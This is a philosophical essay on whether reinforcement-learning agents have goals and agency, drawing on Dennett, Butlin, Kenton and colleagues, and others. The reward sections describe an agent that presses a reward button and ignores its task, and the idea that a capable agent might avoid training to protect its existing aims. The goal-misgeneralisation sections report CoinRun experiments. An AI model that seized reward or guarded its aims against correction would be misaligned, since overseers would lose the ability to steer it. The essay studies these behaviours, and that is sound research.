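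*There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem proves a claim made by some writers on AI, that any competent system will act like a maximiser of expected utility because it would otherwise waste resources. The paper quotes several versions of this claim. The usual illustration is someone who would pay a cent to swap water for cheese, another to swap the cheese for nuts, and a third to swap the nuts for water, and who would end up with the same water and three cents less. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to people who meet its conditions, so it doesn't show that everyone else loses money. A person who can't rank cheese against nuts breaks one of those conditions, but can avoid losses by never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down.

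Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection. Even if an agent does maximise expected utility, this doesn't show that it has a goal, because we can find a suitable utility function for any behaviour at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise

Every agent, even a robot that only twitches, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to whatever it does. If a jammed wheel always pulled an agent left at a fork, the agent would be maximising the utility of turning left.

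The utility function can fit any behaviour because it can depend on the agent's own actions and on the whole history. Some behaviour no longer fits if utility can depend only on the outcome. For example, after the cheese goes bad, the model-free agent goes left to the cheese twice and then right to the water. No fixed ranking of outcomes gives that result, because the agent would have to prefer the spoiled cheese on the first two visits and the water on the third. But the theorems don't require utility to depend only on outcomes, so that restriction needs a separate argument.

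Training might give an agent a goal. Rewards usually depend on results, so an agent that ran in circles would collect fewer rewards than one that went straight to the cheese. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is a reason to expect some agents to have goals, but we still can't infer a goal from the existence of a utility function.

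Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion from within reinforcement learning. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour have the same problem, because if every reward is 0, every policy has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a goal depends on a principle we choose, such as a preference for simple explanations, and they call that choice arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, since a principle that counts the broken thermostat as an agent helps little with prediction.

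### The intentional stance and the complete table

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as having them. We can predict a chess computer from its circuits (the physical stance), from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have as a chess player (the intentional stance). In practice, only the intentional stance helps an opponent choose a move.

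Both agents at the fork pass Dennett's test while the maze stays the same. After the cheese goes bad, assuming that each agent wants reward and knows what it has eaten correctly predicts that the model-based agent will turn right, but gives the wrong prediction for the model-free agent. We could add that the model-free agent hasn't yet realised what the bad cheese means for the maze, but a description of its table and learning rate predicts its turns (left, left, right) without that addition. By Dennett's test, the model-free agent therefore has a goal only in a limited range of situations.

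*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a numerical version of this idea, taken from Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares how probable the behaviour would be if the system were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the system were a device following a fixed rule. Suppose an agent finds the cheese in all ten mazes we build, each with the cheese placed randomly on the left or right. If we thought beforehand that the agent was equally likely to want cheese or water, and would pursue either perfectly, its behaviour had a probability of 1/2. If it were following a list of ten turns, and every list was equally likely, the probability was 1/1,024. The goal is the better explanation by 512 to 1. With only one maze, both probabilities are 1/2, so the comparison favours neither explanation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar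 and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism of Orseau's approach, that a goal can't describe a single yes-or-no decision more briefly than stating the decision does.

An agent that happened to store the right ten turns would also get 512 to 1. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used this possibility to argue against judging minds by their behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the people who wrote them.

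One reply is that no one could build such a machine. If the judge could choose from 1,000 sentences at each of ten turns, the table would have to cover 10³⁰ conversations. A real system that talks well must therefore work in some other way, and the intentional stance is a good guide to real systems. But this reply doesn't apply to small tables. Shah's example, quoted in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, is a pair of programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table, which is easy to store because the game has fewer than 6,000 positions. Shah finds it intuitive that only the first is goal-driven.

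The two programs play identically only while the rules stay the same. If three in a row became a loss, we could change one rule in the searching program, but we would have to rewrite most of the other program's table. Someone who follows Dennett can take that difference into account, because predictions about a changed game are still predictions about behaviour. Block's machine also differs from the agent at the fork because people wrote the machine's answers, whereas the agent filled in its own table from the results of its actions.

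### What the agent's history adds

Butlin thinks that this kind of history gives a system goals. His 2022 paper starts from Dretske's idea that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because of what that state indicates. This description fits both a bird that learns to peck at red pellets and AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs. AlexNet's panda-detecting states came to produce the label "panda" because they correlated with pandas, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything.

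AlexNet learned by supervised learning, from correct labels, and its own outputs had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an output changes the next input, and the feedback consists of a reward and a new state without any correct answer. To do well, the system has to learn to reach states from which more reward is available. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

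1. It produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
2. This process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

In Butlin's sense, all agents, and only agents, have goals. The agent at the fork qualifies because its learning raised the value of going left based on what it could do next in L. An agent that learns only from the total reward at the end of each run also qualifies, since that total depends on where its actions led. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't usually qualify, because pulling one lever doesn't change what it faces next. By the same reasoning, an agent at the fork with a discount factor of 0 would have at best a weak claim, because its learning would ignore everything after the next reward.

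Butlin distinguishes goals from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is why hearts persisted, and it can perform that function well or badly, but it has no goals. Similarly, training gives AlexNet's weights a function. A goal belongs to a whole system whose outputs we can explain by their contribution to reward over a series of interactions. Language models trained only to predict the next word don't have goals in this sense, since their predictions don't affect the text they see in training. Butlin notes that some of them later go through reinforcement learning, which can give them a history of interactions in which their outputs contributed to reward.

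Suppose three agents at the fork have the same table, with 9 for left and 7.2 for right. The first learned these values from rewards, the second learned to copy the first's choices through supervised learning, and an engineer typed in the third's values. On Butlin's account, only the first has a goal, although all three will behave identically as long as nobody retrains them. He accepts this kind of consequence even for people, holding that if lightning in a swamp produced an exact replica of an adult human by chance, the replica would not immediately be an agent.

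Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the account. Its advantage is explaining where a standard of success comes from. The typed-in table leads the agent to cheese, but nothing about the agent makes reaching the cheese a success. It is less clear why only learning can supply a standard. Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or design could set up the same connections, and Butlin grants Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it. One can accept that the agent's history explains why it goes left and still doubt that this history affects what the agent is now trying to do.

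The doubt is strongest when learning has stopped. If an engineer switches off all updates and the cheese then goes bad, the agent will keep going left forever. Butlin considers tying agency to the ability to learn, which would mean that this agent stopped being one when the engineer froze its values. He prefers to ask what caused each output. Going left still results from a process that was sensitive to what going left made possible, so it is still an action. On this view, the agent is failing at its old goal and has not acquired a new goal of going left. By the same reasoning, a new learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

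### Whether the agent would change its policy

Kenton and colleagues give a different answer about frozen agents. They define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips and goes the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse's probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it chooses right, and 30% if it chooses left.

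Suppose the cheese is now usually on the left, and the mouse has had time to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, that is evidence that it was choosing in order to get the cheese. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it goes the opposite way from the one it chose more than half the time. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

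To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph with extra variables for the rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is, where the cheese is placed and the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes one rule, lets the system adapt, and checks whether the policy changes. The graph can also show the mouse's goal. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means. It responds to where the cheese is placed because it is trying to get the cheese.

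A change made after the policy has become fixed doesn't count, because the system has no chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different world, but that the learned policy in general is not. Similarly, if someone rewired a thermostat's heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

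The maze in which the experimenter swaps the two rooms shows how much depends on what we count as the system.

| System | What happens after the swap |
|---|---|
| Frozen table | Goes left forever |
| Table that keeps learning but always takes the higher value | Keeps going left, because the value of left falls towards 7.2 but never below it |
| Table that keeps learning and sometimes tries the other passage | Comes to go right |
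| Training process, started again in the new maze | Produces an agent that goes right |

Learning alone is therefore not enough to meet the criterion, because the agent also has to explore. A network can sometimes adapt even when its weights are frozen. The frozen Sokoban network planned a new route when a wall appeared, because it could see the wall, but it would probably not adapt to a hidden change in how the boxes move. It meets the criterion for some changes but not all, which may be why Kenton and colleagues say only that learned policies are not agents "in general".

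One reader of Kenton and colleagues' online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical things, and that a policy together with the process that created it is an odd candidate. The reader suggested a word such as "consequentialist" for systems that meet the criterion. The oddity matters in practice if someone copies the frozen table into a robot and sends it away. The training process is then no longer there to pursue anything, but the robot still goes left. Kenton and colleagues can say only that the robot inherited its direction from something that was an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues soften the contrast by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. Following Dennett, they distinguish adapting through evolution, experience, planning and learning from others.

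The criterion can also divide one learner into two agents. In the summary's example, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose. The critic would change its estimates if actions had different effects, because it is trying to be accurate. The actor would change its choice only if the estimates changed. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. The reader who objected to the definition preferred to model the two as one agent, with the critic's estimates as part of how it chooses. The same choice between one agent and two arises at the fork, where one rule corrects the values and another picks the larger one.

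### Whether goals require a world model

*Discovering Agents* examines how a system responds without specifying its internal workings. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that the important difference may be internal. It notes that a standard reinforcement learning textbook compares model-based agents with what psychologists call goal-directed control, and model-free agents with habit. Shah's two noughts-and-crosses players seem to fit the same division. However, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* also points out that habits usually suit the environment in which they formed, whereas Shah's twitching robot isn't suited to anything.

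In the discussion, Shah rejected the equation. Game-playing systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned without a model but seem fairly goal-directed, and Shah thinks there is a smooth range between habit and goal-directed thought. Shah also gave the example of a robot that gets out of mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected and requires no model of the maze. The author replied that a robot that had learned this rule would presumably have inferred it from a model of mazes. Shah meant a robot with the rule built in, and still found it somewhat goal-directed. Another participant argued that being an agent depends on how well we can describe a system as one, not on the concepts its programmers used.

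The wall-following robot is a good counterexample to the claim that reaching a result flexibly requires a model. If we move the walls, it will still find the exit. But it can't respond to a change in what the exit is worth, and would still walk out if there were a fire outside. The game-playing systems are weaker counterexamples than they seemed, because they may have learned to plan, as the Sokoban networks did. A model isn't sufficient for flexibility either, and Shah agreed that an agent whose model never changed with its environment would be less goal-directed.

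### Reward as the goal

If the trained agent does have a goal, we still have to say what it is. In the fork example, it could be the reward signal (the number 10), the thing that triggered the reward during training (the cheese), or whatever the policy now steers towards (the room at the end of the left-hand passage).

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained neural networks usually don't try to maximise reward, although textbooks often describe reinforcement learners that way. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task unrewarded. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens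 computations about the button only if the robot was already choosing actions in order to get the button pressed.

Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in view, training favours agents that seek red things as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Evolution likewise selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

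Turner allows an exception for learning methods that provably converge on the policy with the highest return, provided that the agent tries every action often enough. Such a method can be used to update the table at the fork. Suppose a button at the fork gives a reward of 20 and ends the run. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single press raises the button's value from 0 to 10, which is more than the 9 for going left. From then on the agent presses the button and ignores the cheese. If it never tries the button, it will keep going left. Turner thinks that a capable agent in the real world can't try everything and might avoid the button to protect the aims it already has. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner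 and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

The button example suggests that each side is right about something different. While the agent is still exploring and updating its table, its behaviour adapts to changes in reward. If someone disconnects the button after its value has reached 20, the agent presses it twice without reward and then goes back to the cheese. An agent with a frozen table would press the disconnected button forever. Reward explains where the table's values came from and how they will change during learning, but an agent with a frozen table no longer responds to reward at all.

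### Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues trained networks on simple video games, then changed the games to test what the networks would pursue once reward was separated from the features that usually accompanied it. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong thing.

| Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
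|---|---|---|
| A coin at the right-hand end of every level | The coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, often past the coin |
| Cheese in the top right corner of every maze | The cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line as the target | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Reward for opening chests, with keys in short supply | More keys than chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

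The coin game, CoinRun, became the standard example. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had not lost its ability to play. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

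These experiments show that a network trained to get reward need not steer towards what the reward tracked, but it is less clear what it does steer towards. The coin agent might be moving right or looking for the wall at the end of the level. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured moving right, but they also found that the part of the network that estimates return had learned to value a location instead. One network can therefore contain two different stand-ins for the coin. The coin itself may also have had some influence. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, though the standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

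Later work has looked for ways to prevent the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training an agent to maximise average reward with training it to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. If the coin is in an unusual place in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores it in those levels loses little reward on average but has very high regret there. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

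In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict what agents would pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen. They gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often an agent picks one object over the other. If an agent picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time, and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, it should pick the cross over the diamond 88% of the time.

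Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs. These scores are in effect a utility function, but unlike the function in Shah's objection, they could have failed to predict the agent's choices. Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between pairs of objects, so their consistency is good evidence of stable preferences. The preferences also reflected the whole training history. Agents kept valuing features of their first target after training on the second, and reversing the order of the targets could change the result considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue.

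The plain table at the fork can't misgeneralise in this way, because a new location is a new row with no learned value. A network treats new situations like familiar ones that look similar, which gives it something closer to a goal of its own, and that goal can differ from the one its trainers intended. On Butlin's account, the coin agent acts as it does because such actions contributed to reward in the past, so it is now failing, but judged by what it steers towards, it is succeeding at getting to the end of the level. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second lets us predict where the agent will go next.

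### Reward as evidence

People don't have a reward function that someone wrote and can look up, as engineers can for the agents they build. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that theories of human motivation give expected reward two incompatible roles. It has to be simple enough to act as an innate teaching signal, and it also has to be what we ultimately want. If reward is only an innate signal, then science and friendship are just ways of triggering it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it. If reward comes from achieving goals we have acquired, then we would seem to have needed a goal already in order to learn them.

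His solution is to treat the reward signal as evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind tries to estimate and obtain. He compares this to vision, where signals from the eye carry information about how far away an object is, but we perceive the distance, not the signal. Someone who learns that a pleasant feeling came from pressing a button can discount it, as one discounts an optical illusion. Similarly, a person who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories can want it less without tasting it again.

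Under this proposal, ordinary temporal-difference learning still works if the signal is right on average. Suppose the basic value of the cheese is 10 and the signal is 8 half the time and 12 the other half. With a suitably decreasing learning rate, the learned value of going left settles at 9, as before. But if the basic value is 2 and the signal is always 10, the agent still learns a value of 9 for going left, when the correct value is 1.8. It then passes up the water, and more experience of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

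The proposal explains why people can criticise their own rewards, but little of it applies to the agent at the fork. That agent cannot check whether a signal is misleading, and it learns from the signal alone. De Font-Reaulx treats standard reinforcement learning as a special case in which the signal and the target are the same. For people, he defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Someone could aim at holiness in this sense even if nothing in the world were holy. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes our estimates of basic value correct, so his theory describes the kind of quantity people pursue without specifying what would count as getting it.

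Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give up the assumption that a goal has to be a quantity to maximise. They define a goal as a ranking of the patterns of experience that different policies would produce. A hungry rat ranks policies by how likely they are to lead to food, and the same rat ranks them differently when it is thirsty. Some goals of this kind don't correspond to any reward in the simple maze. Suppose an agent wants to visit the two rooms equally often. If the rooms give rewards x and y, and the agent goes left with probability p, its expected return is:

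0.9 × [px + (1 − p)y]

This is linear in p, so if x and y differ, the return is highest when the agent always goes left or always goes right. If they are equal, every p is equally good. No choice of x and y makes an even split the single best policy. We could reward the agent for alternating if its state recorded which room it visited last, but we would then be choosing its states to suit the goal. Amir and colleagues propose that the goals of animals and people similarly determine which situations they treat as different.

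## What genuine agency would require

Even if the agent at the fork has a goal, it may not act in the sense that people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard view, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that an agent is something that can act intentionally and that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. In Davidson's version, a desire and a belief together cause the action. For example, a person flips a switch because she wants to see and she believes the switch will light the room.

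An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. If I turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, I turn on the light intentionally but alert the burglar unintentionally. At the fork, "taking the passage with the higher value" and "going to the cheese" describe the same turn. The model-based agent might do either of these intentionally, since its search includes the cheese room. The agent with only a table of values could at most do the first intentionally.

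The standard view seems too strict, because simple animals appear to act even if they have no beliefs or desires. We can keep it as an account of one important kind of agency and allow that there are simpler kinds. Butlin and Dung both do this, but they disagree about what forward search adds.

### Acting for a reason with a model

Butlin (2023) argues that forward search with a model amounts to something like acting for reasons. At the fork, the model-based agent represents that left leads to passage L, that L leads to the cheese room, and that entering that room brings a reward of 10. Given the agent's goal, these facts count in favour of going left. The agent combines them and goes left because of the result, so it acts on the basis of facts that favour its action, which Butlin takes to be acting for a reason.

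The last step is the weakest. When you reach for a cup, your brain calculates where various movements would take your hand, using representations that you can't reflect on or consciously experience. Dung argues that if calculating outcomes were enough for intentional action, behaviour driven by these calculations might count as intentional too. For Dung, a reason has to belong to the whole system. Butlin could reply that the simple model-based agent has no larger self for its search to be hidden from. That is true, but it doesn't show that the search gives the agent a reason of its own.

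The argument may also count too many agents as acting for reasons. If the stored 9 represents the return from going left, it represents a fact that favours going left, and the value-table agent acts on it. Someone who picks an envelope because a trusted friend said it was worth more surely acts for a reason. To exclude the table, Butlin would need to say that "this is the better option" is a conclusion that reasons support rather than a reason itself. Some philosophers hold this view. In the envelope case, they could say the reason is the friend's advice, whereas the table contains no record of what its 9 is based on.

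### Five dimensions of agency

Dung thinks that it often makes no sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, because one may have more in some respects and less in others. The account therefore gives each system a profile on five dimensions. This is roughly how the agents at the fork compare:

| Dimension | Table of values | Forward search with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it favours some results, but stores values for actions only | High: it combines the worth of outcomes with information about what leads to them |
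| Autonomy: starting its own behaviour, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Moves without prompting and learns its values | Moves without prompting and also learns how the maze works |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without help | Low in a simulated maze, high in a robot that works alone | The same |
| Planning | Minimal: it has learned to pass up a crumb for a later reward | At least minimal, and higher if it can make coherent plans over long periods |
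| Intentionality: acting for reasons | None | Possibly some of what belief requires, but no reflection on reasons |

An agent that chooses actions from a table of learned values can do surprisingly well on Dung's planning dimension. Dung requires only a learned sensitivity to the fact that one result is useful for getting another, and counts both long-range prediction and making decisions that depend on one another. The table can reflect a distant reward that a short forward search would miss, so an agent that never considers a sequence of actions could do better on part of this dimension than one that searches a few steps ahead.

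Efficacy is odd in a different way, because it can change while the agent stays the same. Copying the table from a simulation into a robot would increase the agent's efficacy without changing any value in the table. Dung similarly accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency in this respect but full agency in the others. It might be clearer to say that they have less power to carry out what they decide.

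Dung begins the discussion of intentionality with belief, using an account from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On their account, a system with beliefs must hold information separately from its motivation, so that it can combine each piece with other information and with different desires. The information must have some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects or properties. The system must also notice new information, group it with what it already has about the same thing, and revise what turns out to be wrong.

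The table does badly on this test. Its value of 9 combines how the maze works with how much the agent gains, and the agent can't separate the two to use either with a different desire. The agent does revise the number when returns change. The model-based agent keeps rewards and transitions apart, so it can use the same transitions with new rewards. But a plain table of transitions barely groups similar cases. If the agent learns that one wooden door is locked, it still has no information about the next one. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based systems might meet all the conditions.

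Even beliefs would not be enough, in Dung's view, because the agent must also make its reasons its own. An agent that can think about its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them, would meet this condition. But Dung leaves open whether there are simpler ways to meet it, so the account doesn't prove that forward search is insufficient. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished persons from other agents by a similar kind of reflection, wanting to have certain desires and not others. A dog that brings its lead because it wants a walk seems to act for a reason without reflecting on it. Reflection may therefore be a better test for human agency than for acting for reasons in general.

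### Trying acts out and testing them in thought

Daniel Dennett similarly distinguished creatures that learn by acting from creatures that can test an act in advance. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) explains the four kinds of creature in his scheme. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat what works. Popperian creatures test options internally and discard the bad ones before acting. They are named after Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures also use tools for thinking that others have invented, especially language.

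The agent with a table of values is Skinnerian, and the agent that searches forward is Popperian. Suppose both see the floor of the cheese room collapse while they are outside the maze. The Popperian agent can add the hole to its model and turn right at the fork, but the Skinnerian agent has to fall in at least once before it learns to do so. *Agency as a functional kind* treats counterfactual models of an action's outcomes as essential to agency, so it in effect denies that the Skinnerian agent is an agent.

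Dennett sometimes uses a much weaker standard, on which a creature is Popperian if it uses any information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries. Fish meet this standard, and a network like DQN probably would too, since it carries values over from familiar screens to new ones. Godfrey-Smith objects that even classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, would then be enough. For the trial of a behaviour to be internal, something inside the creature has to assess the consequences.

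The 9 is not such an assessor, even though it ranks going left before the agent moves. The agent has that value only because it has already made the trip and collected the reward, so the testing took place in the maze. A Dyna agent, which retrains its values on steps simulated by a world model, does some of the testing internally.

Godfrey-Smith adds Humean creatures to Dennett's scheme. These learn by classical conditioning but not from the consequences of their actions. Such an animal could learn that food follows when the lever goes down, but this would give it no reason to press the lever. An agent that has learned only V(L) = 10 is in much the same position at the fork. Learning from consequences also seems rarer in nature than classical conditioning. A 2013 review by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng lists classical conditioning in most of the animal groups it covers, including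 a worm with only 302 neurons. It lists learning from consequences in bees, crabs and crickets but not in spiders or wasps. Some of these gaps may exist because nobody has run the right experiment, but they suggest that even a Skinnerian agent does something fairly demanding.

Searching forward also differs from understanding causes. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it understands causes, it could work out that it can bring down fruit by shaking the branch, even if it has never shaken one. Godfrey-Smith calls such creatures Pearlian, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that set up a similar situation. The children worked out the new action, but the crows only repeated actions that had already brought them food.

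A simple model-based agent would probably do no better than the crows. R-Max, for example, learns what follows each action by taking it, so it would have no information about shaking branches until it had shaken one. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether a creature could be Popperian without being Pearlian. R-Max suggests it could, though only for kinds of action the agent has already tried.

### Intent without planning

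People do many things intentionally without planning them. A driver who brakes at a red light does so on purpose, but probably without imagining the alternatives first. One argument that model-free agents can have intent starts from such cases. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their act may bring it about, and act on that belief. The definition doesn't include planning. Lawyers also haven't needed to settle whether intent belongs to fast, habitual thinking or to slow deliberation, because most people do both.

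If we take the outcome to be reward, the agent at the fork comes close to meeting Duff's definition. Its rule for choosing serves as a desire for reward, the stored 9 serves as a belief that going left will bring reward, and the agent goes left because of that number. The agent does not meet the definition if the outcome is the cheese, because it lacks the necessary belief: nothing it consults at the fork links going left with cheese.

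This matters because legal questions are usually about particular outcomes. Suppose there is a pane of glass in the left-hand passage. In one maze, the agent has to break the glass to reach the cheese, so breaking it is a means to the cheese. In another, the glass stands beside the path and shatters as a side effect of the agent walking past. If both routes take the same number of steps, going left has a value of 9 in both mazes, and the agent's stored values can't show whether it broke the glass on purpose. A model-based agent's transitions could show this, because its model would predict only for the first maze that the agent can't reach the cheese while the glass is intact.

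The analogy with human habits doesn't show that a model-free agent has beliefs about what its actions do. A driver who brakes by habit still knows what the brake does, even when not thinking about it, and would do something else on hearing that the brake had failed. A typical model-free agent has no second way of deciding that could supply such a belief, so the belief would have to come from its lookup alone.

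Habit may not be the right comparison. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the usual match between habits and model-free learning "tenuous". Their first objection is that reinforcement learning adjusts actions in response to past reinforcement. In an older sense of the word, a habit is a response that a situation triggers because the animal has often made it there, regardless of the results. The agent at the fork is more sensitive to results, since it would eventually stop going left if the cheese stayed bad.

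Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* offers a way to accept part of the argument for intent. Some philosophers explain actions by facts outside the mind, such as what a behaviour has achieved in the past, while others explain them by beliefs and desires. Butterfill argues that each is right about some actions, since we do some things because we are aware of reasons for them and others without that awareness. Going left could then be purposive because left turns have led to reward, even if the agent has no belief about the cheese. "Purposive" seems a better word for this than "intended" because it doesn't imply that the agent had a particular result in mind.

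### Feelings as an evaluative model

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different explanation of how people can respond to reasons without deliberating. He argues that the affective system, the parts of the brain involved in emotion and reward, models and evaluates situations, actions and outcomes. Someone about to make a joke might feel uneasy because it would hurt a friend, and hold back without stopping to think. In Railton's view, deliberation itself builds on this kind of evaluation.

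In *Comment*, Hochstetter and Wong (2017) summarise four problems that Railton thinks any theory of acting for a reason must solve. One is that a reason can cause an act in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the man's fall, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Another problem is a threatened regress. If guiding what I do by a reason is itself something I do for a reason, I need a further reason for that, and so on without end. A theory must also explain how people respond to reasons without deliberating, and how a person's real reason differs from a story made up afterwards.

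An evaluation that guides action without being a further act would stop the regress. The agent at the fork has something like this, since comparing 9 with 7.2 isn't another choice that needs its own reason. But Railton's solution requires the agent to model outcomes as well as evaluate them. The person who holds back the joke, for example, is responding to the hurt it would cause. Railton's account therefore supports the claim that a model-based agent could act for reasons without deliberating, but gives much less support to the same claim about an agent that has only a table of values.

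Hochstetter and Wong doubt that the affective system can do all this. Avoiding cases like the climber's also requires the motor system, which plans and controls movements, and emotions influence behaviour in other ways besides evaluation. When people freeze at a threat, for example, their muscles stiffen and their heart slows, while heightened attention helps to prepare a response. Hochstetter and Wong also point out that the four problems mostly assume that mental states cause actions, which philosophers in Anscombe's tradition reject. These are good reasons to think that affect is one source of control among several, but they don't undermine the more modest claim that evaluating outcomes can guide action without deliberation.

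### Commitments that last

The accounts so far concern single choices, but people also commit themselves to future actions. "We are planning creatures," writes Michael Bratman in *Two Faces of Intention*, and we often settle in advance what we will do. On his theory, an intention for the future differs from both a desire and a belief. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes the three features Bratman treats as central, which are that intentions control conduct, have inertia, and feed into further reasoning. Sinhababu thinks desires and beliefs can account for all three.

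Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, illustrates the theory with someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. They intend to cook pasta on Saturday, so they form an intention to go to the shop. The plan is partial, since it includes buying cheese but doesn't specify how many grams. It also lets them ignore options that don't fit, such as visiting a music shop. They can reconsider the plan if something important comes up. Similarly, someone with tickets for a Broadway musical might reconsider if a favourite artist announced a concert at home on the same night.

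In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. The agent ignores options that conflict with its plans unless a separate check lets one through. This check has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani proposes that the agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. By the same reasoning, an agent that chooses from a table of values would save little effort by forming intentions, since comparing two stored numbers already takes about as little effort as a decision can.

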